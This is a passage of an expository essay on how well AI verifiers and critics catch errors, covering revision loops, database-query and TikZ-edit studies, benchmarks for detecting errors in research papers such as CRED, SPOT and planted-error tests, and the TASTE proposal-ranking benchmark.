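A false acceptance ends a revision loop for good, whereas a verifier can correct a false alarm when it sees the output again.

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability *a* each time it sees one, and let *r* be the repair rate, as before. If the verifier always accepts correct outputs and the number of rounds is unlimited, the chance that a wrong output is eventually repaired is

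*(1 − a)·r / (a + (1 − a)·r)*

If half of all critiques lead to a successful repair (*r* = 0.5), the loop eventually fixes 82% of wrong outputs when the verifier accepts 10% of them at each check (*a* = 0.1), but only 25% when it accepts 60% (*a* = 0.6). Even if every critique led to a successful repair, a loop with the 60% acceptance rate would fix only 40% of wrong outputs, because the verifier would accept the rest at the first check.

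*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin by turning them into database queries. A query can run normally and still compute the wrong thing. For example, when asked for pedestrian crashes in each season, the system returned twelve monthly totals. The researchers had reference answers for 300 test questions, but the system has none when an analyst asks something new.

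Qwen-2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the queries and also judged the results. Of the 297 queries that ran, 242 gave the right result and 55 did not.

| Version of the judge | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 (60.0%) | 17 (7.0%) |
| With definitions of the database fields | 31 (56.4%) | 14 (5.8%) |
| With a checklist linked to evidence | 51 (92.7%) | 3 (1.2%) |

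The checklist made the judge accept nearly everything, and the experiment doesn't show why. Rubrics worked well for the Universal Verifier, but it used a much stronger model and gathered evidence for each criterion in separate steps.

Field definitions hardly changed the verdicts but improved the final answers. In the full loop, the original judge's feedback led to two repairs and two new errors, so accuracy stayed at 80.7%. With definitions, the loop made eight repairs and one new error, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. If the judges caught as many wrong results in the loop as in the table (22 without definitions and 24 with them), the share repaired rose from about 9% to 33%. The definitions therefore seem to have improved the critiques more than the verdicts. In one case, a query about motorcycles used the field `BIKEFLAG`, which records bicycles, and feedback from the judge with definitions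 led the generator to the right field.

Zhu and colleagues then added the query's results, relevant definitions and suggested repair patterns to the feedback. Accuracy rose to 83.7%, but this further gain could be due to chance. They designed both changes after studying failures on the same 300 questions, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

### Good scorers and good guides

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher et al., 2026) recommends measuring a verifier's decisions separately from its guidance, because a verifier can be good at one and poor at the other. The study used TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. A generator edits a program to follow an instruction, such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark, and might remove the fins by mistake. The verifier returns a score and a critique, and the generator tries again until it gets a perfect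 score or has made five attempts. Eight people rated the resulting pictures for 100 such edits.

False acceptance was common here too. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own edits from the code and the pictures, 29% of the edits it accepted were imperfect, even at the best threshold for its scores. The figure was about 70% when the smaller Qwen3-VL judged its own edits.

A verifier can score work less accurately and still give more useful feedback. Gemini scored Qwen's edits less accurately with only the code than with only the pictures (F1 of 0.68 against 0.78). Yet its feedback led to as many as 16 or 17 additional perfect edits when it had the code, with or without the pictures, compared with 11 when it had only the pictures. The code may have helped Gemini tell Qwen what to change.

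Another verifier returned only a score, based on how closely each picture resembled ones that people had already rated perfect. Gemini's perfect edits rose from about 75 to as many as 85 with this verifier, but by only about two with its own best critiques. By contrast, Qwen made 33 to 36 perfect edits with Gemini's critiques, but only 28 to 30 with either the score alone or a fixed message that the edit had not been applied. Because the score-only verifier had an answer key that a developer would normally lack, its result shows how much it helps to know when to stop, not what an ordinary verifier can achieve.

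The fixed message made Gemini's results worse because it prompted Gemini to revise its first edits, most of which were already perfect.

Reux and colleagues also read 138 critiques along with the edits before and after them. Most revisions left the quality unchanged, often because Qwen didn't act on the critique or made changes that didn't affect the picture, such as adding comments to the code. The critiques that led to perfect edits usually identified the exact problem and what to change, covered every remaining fault and kept to the original instruction.

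## Finding errors in research papers

A research paper has no answer key, but many of its claims are plainly right or wrong. For example, a table may contradict the text, or a regression may use different data from what the paper describes. Since early 2025, models have become far better at finding such errors. They are still poor at judging whether research is worth doing, and people find that kind of criticism much harder to check.

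### CRED and the rise in recall

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers, each evaluating a policy such as a tax or a law. They needed an automatic checker because they couldn't afford to have all the papers reviewed. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) describes the benchmark they built to measure how reliably models detect errors in such papers.

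The benchmark is based on a list of error types called CRED, short for Classification of Research Errors and Defects. The list covers critical errors that a policy evaluation could contain, and its creators expect to keep revising it. In their example, researchers claim in a paper that they downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, used a particular kind of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good verifier should report any false claim about the source, method, effect or p-value.

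Recall on papers with a single error has risen very quickly. The last column applies each rate to 1,000 such papers.

| Best verifiers | Recall | Errors missed in 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, the first reasoning models | about 30% | about 700 |
| February 2026 | about 83% | about 170 |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | about 10 |

The lowest price of 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, so a check that once cost $9 would now cost about 10 cents. The lowest price of 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Verifiers at these recall levels miss at least half of the errors, and their prices don't show what 99% recall would cost.

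### What 99% recall leaves out

Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, and real papers often do. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers, looking only for objective mistakes, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables. It reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Experts reviewed 316 of the checker's reports and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

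Someone revising a paper wants to know about every error in it. If a paper has six errors and a verifier has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, it catches all six 94% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it catches all six only 53% of the time.

The precision of the 99% system is also unknown. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether reported errors were valid, but only in reports from Codex 5.5 on its high setting, which had the best recall when they selected it. As with OpenAI's critics, a verifier can raise its recall by reporting more errors. One that reported 20 errors in every paper that contained one error could reach 99% recall with a precision of about 5%.

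A reliable confidence score would make false alarms easier to handle. A verifier is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated verifier reports 200 findings at 95% confidence, about 10 are false, and a developer might send all 200 straight to the generator. If the verifier is poorly calibrated and only 70% of those findings are real, 60 are false, and the scores don't show which ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that current scores are too poorly calibrated to show when a person can skip the review.

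CRED recall also covers only the kinds of error on the list, so a verifier could find every listed error in a paper and still miss a serious flaw of another kind.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*) built SPOT, an earlier benchmark, from 91 errors in 83 real papers across ten fields. They drew on withdrawn papers and on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work, and kept only errors that the paper's own authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

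The model reads the whole paper, including the figures, and reports every error it finds with a location and a description. A report counts as a detection only if its location matches a listed error and GPT-4.1 judges that the two descriptions refer to the same problem. All other reports count as false alarms.

One paper, about making porous materials with a strong acid, shows how the scoring works. Its acknowledged error is that several samples in the figures have the wrong labels. OpenAI's o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between the paper's best acid concentration, 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per litre), and the 0.2 M used in its experiments. The acid is 0.2 M before it is added to the mixture, which dilutes it between 12 and 33 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an error that is almost certainly real. The paper gives one material's surface area in square centimetres per gram instead of square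 metres, which makes it 10,000 times too small. Both reports counted as false alarms because neither matched a listed error.

The best of the ten models, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so only about one in 16 of the errors it reported matched a listed error. The scoring rule understates precision, but probably not by much for these models. When experts read the reports by o3 and Gemini on two of the papers, the only genuine error they found outside the list was the one about surface area. The other paper was in mathematics, and both models criticised only the one section that its real gap did not affect.

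Repeating the check raised the share of errors o3 found from 18.4% on average in a single run to 37.8% in at least one of four runs. Four independent runs would have found 56% if every error had been equally easy to find, so some errors were evidently much harder for o3 than others. Over four runs, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, although GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of those. The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they found an error.

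Newer models do better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found over 50% of SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. The paper compares this with the original 21.1%, but the comparison exaggerates the progress because the older figure covers every type of error, including errors in images. On the 48 SPOT errors that a reader can find from the text alone, o3 already had a recall of 34.6%. The newer test also used a different grader.

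### Planted errors and natural ones

Benchmarks of natural errors tend to be small because someone has to notice each error before it can be included. Planting errors avoids this problem. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in code, and Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A model then judged whether any of a reviewer's comments matched each planted error.

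| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |

As Litvak notes, Nguyen and colleagues obtained a very similar result in 2026, when the best system found 71.6% of planted errors from eight subject areas. These scores are well below CRED's 99%. Likely reasons include older models, several errors per paper and the deleted text, but nobody has separated their effects.

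Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but combining different systems raised the total to 93. Combining systems also leaves many more comments to read. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check how many were correct. A comment that matched no planted error could still be right, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

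All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (the analysis plan that researchers publish in advance) and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, and a careful reviewer would ask about this. To notice an omission, a verifier has to know what the paper should contain, because there is no faulty sentence to quote. A rubric of required disclosures might help verifiers notice when standard disclosures are missing.

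Planted errors also don't show how often each kind of error occurs in practice. Litvak considered estimating this from detection rates. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type and find five natural ones, there are probably about 50 natural ones in total. But this method can't produce an estimate for types where reviewers catch none of the planted errors, which are the types a developer most needs to know about.

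Natural errors may also be harder to find, since authors and referees have already missed the ones in published papers. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro sometimes produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate recall, but the result is a reason for caution in applying a benchmark's recall to published theory.

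### Choosing between research proposals

A paper with no errors can still be a waste of time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart.

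Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The other models scored 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agent work. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Still, the scores show no sign of the steep improvement seen on CRED.

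Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers would match the chosen answers about 77% of the time, based on scores from people who had not taken part in the same discussion. This estimate is for pairs selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals written for the same question.

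The models' written justifications revealed a bias toward judging proposals by how well they answered their question, which the instructions said not to focus on. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the justifications relied on this criterion in 42% of assessments of those pairs, compared with 5% for the rest. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 with a shared question right. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

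### Criticisms that a reader can check

Recordings of the researchers' discussions show why experts disagree about proposals.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
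| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A verifier could help with about a third of these disagreements by pointing to a passage, an earlier paper or an unclear sentence. The reader can look it up and decide whether the criticism is right, just as a chemist can check the units of a surface area. The first two causes, which account for 44%, can't be checked this way. A critique that a technique won't generalise is a forecast that nobody can confirm until someone does the research, and a critique that the topic is unimportant depends on what the reader values. Meta-verification, which DeepSeek used to check criticisms of proofs, would help little here because the second model would have no fact to compare the criticism with.

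A developer can therefore rely most on a verifier's explanations when the def-ect it describes contradicts something in the paper, its data or its sources. Even these explanations need checking, as o3's mistake about the acid shows, but a reader who knows the method can do so quickly. When a verifier rejects a proposal as unpromising, its reasons may sound just as specific, and a generator that follows them could drop a good idea. *TASTE* scored the models' choices, not their critiques, so a model that prefers the wrong proposal may still have found a real flaw in the better one.
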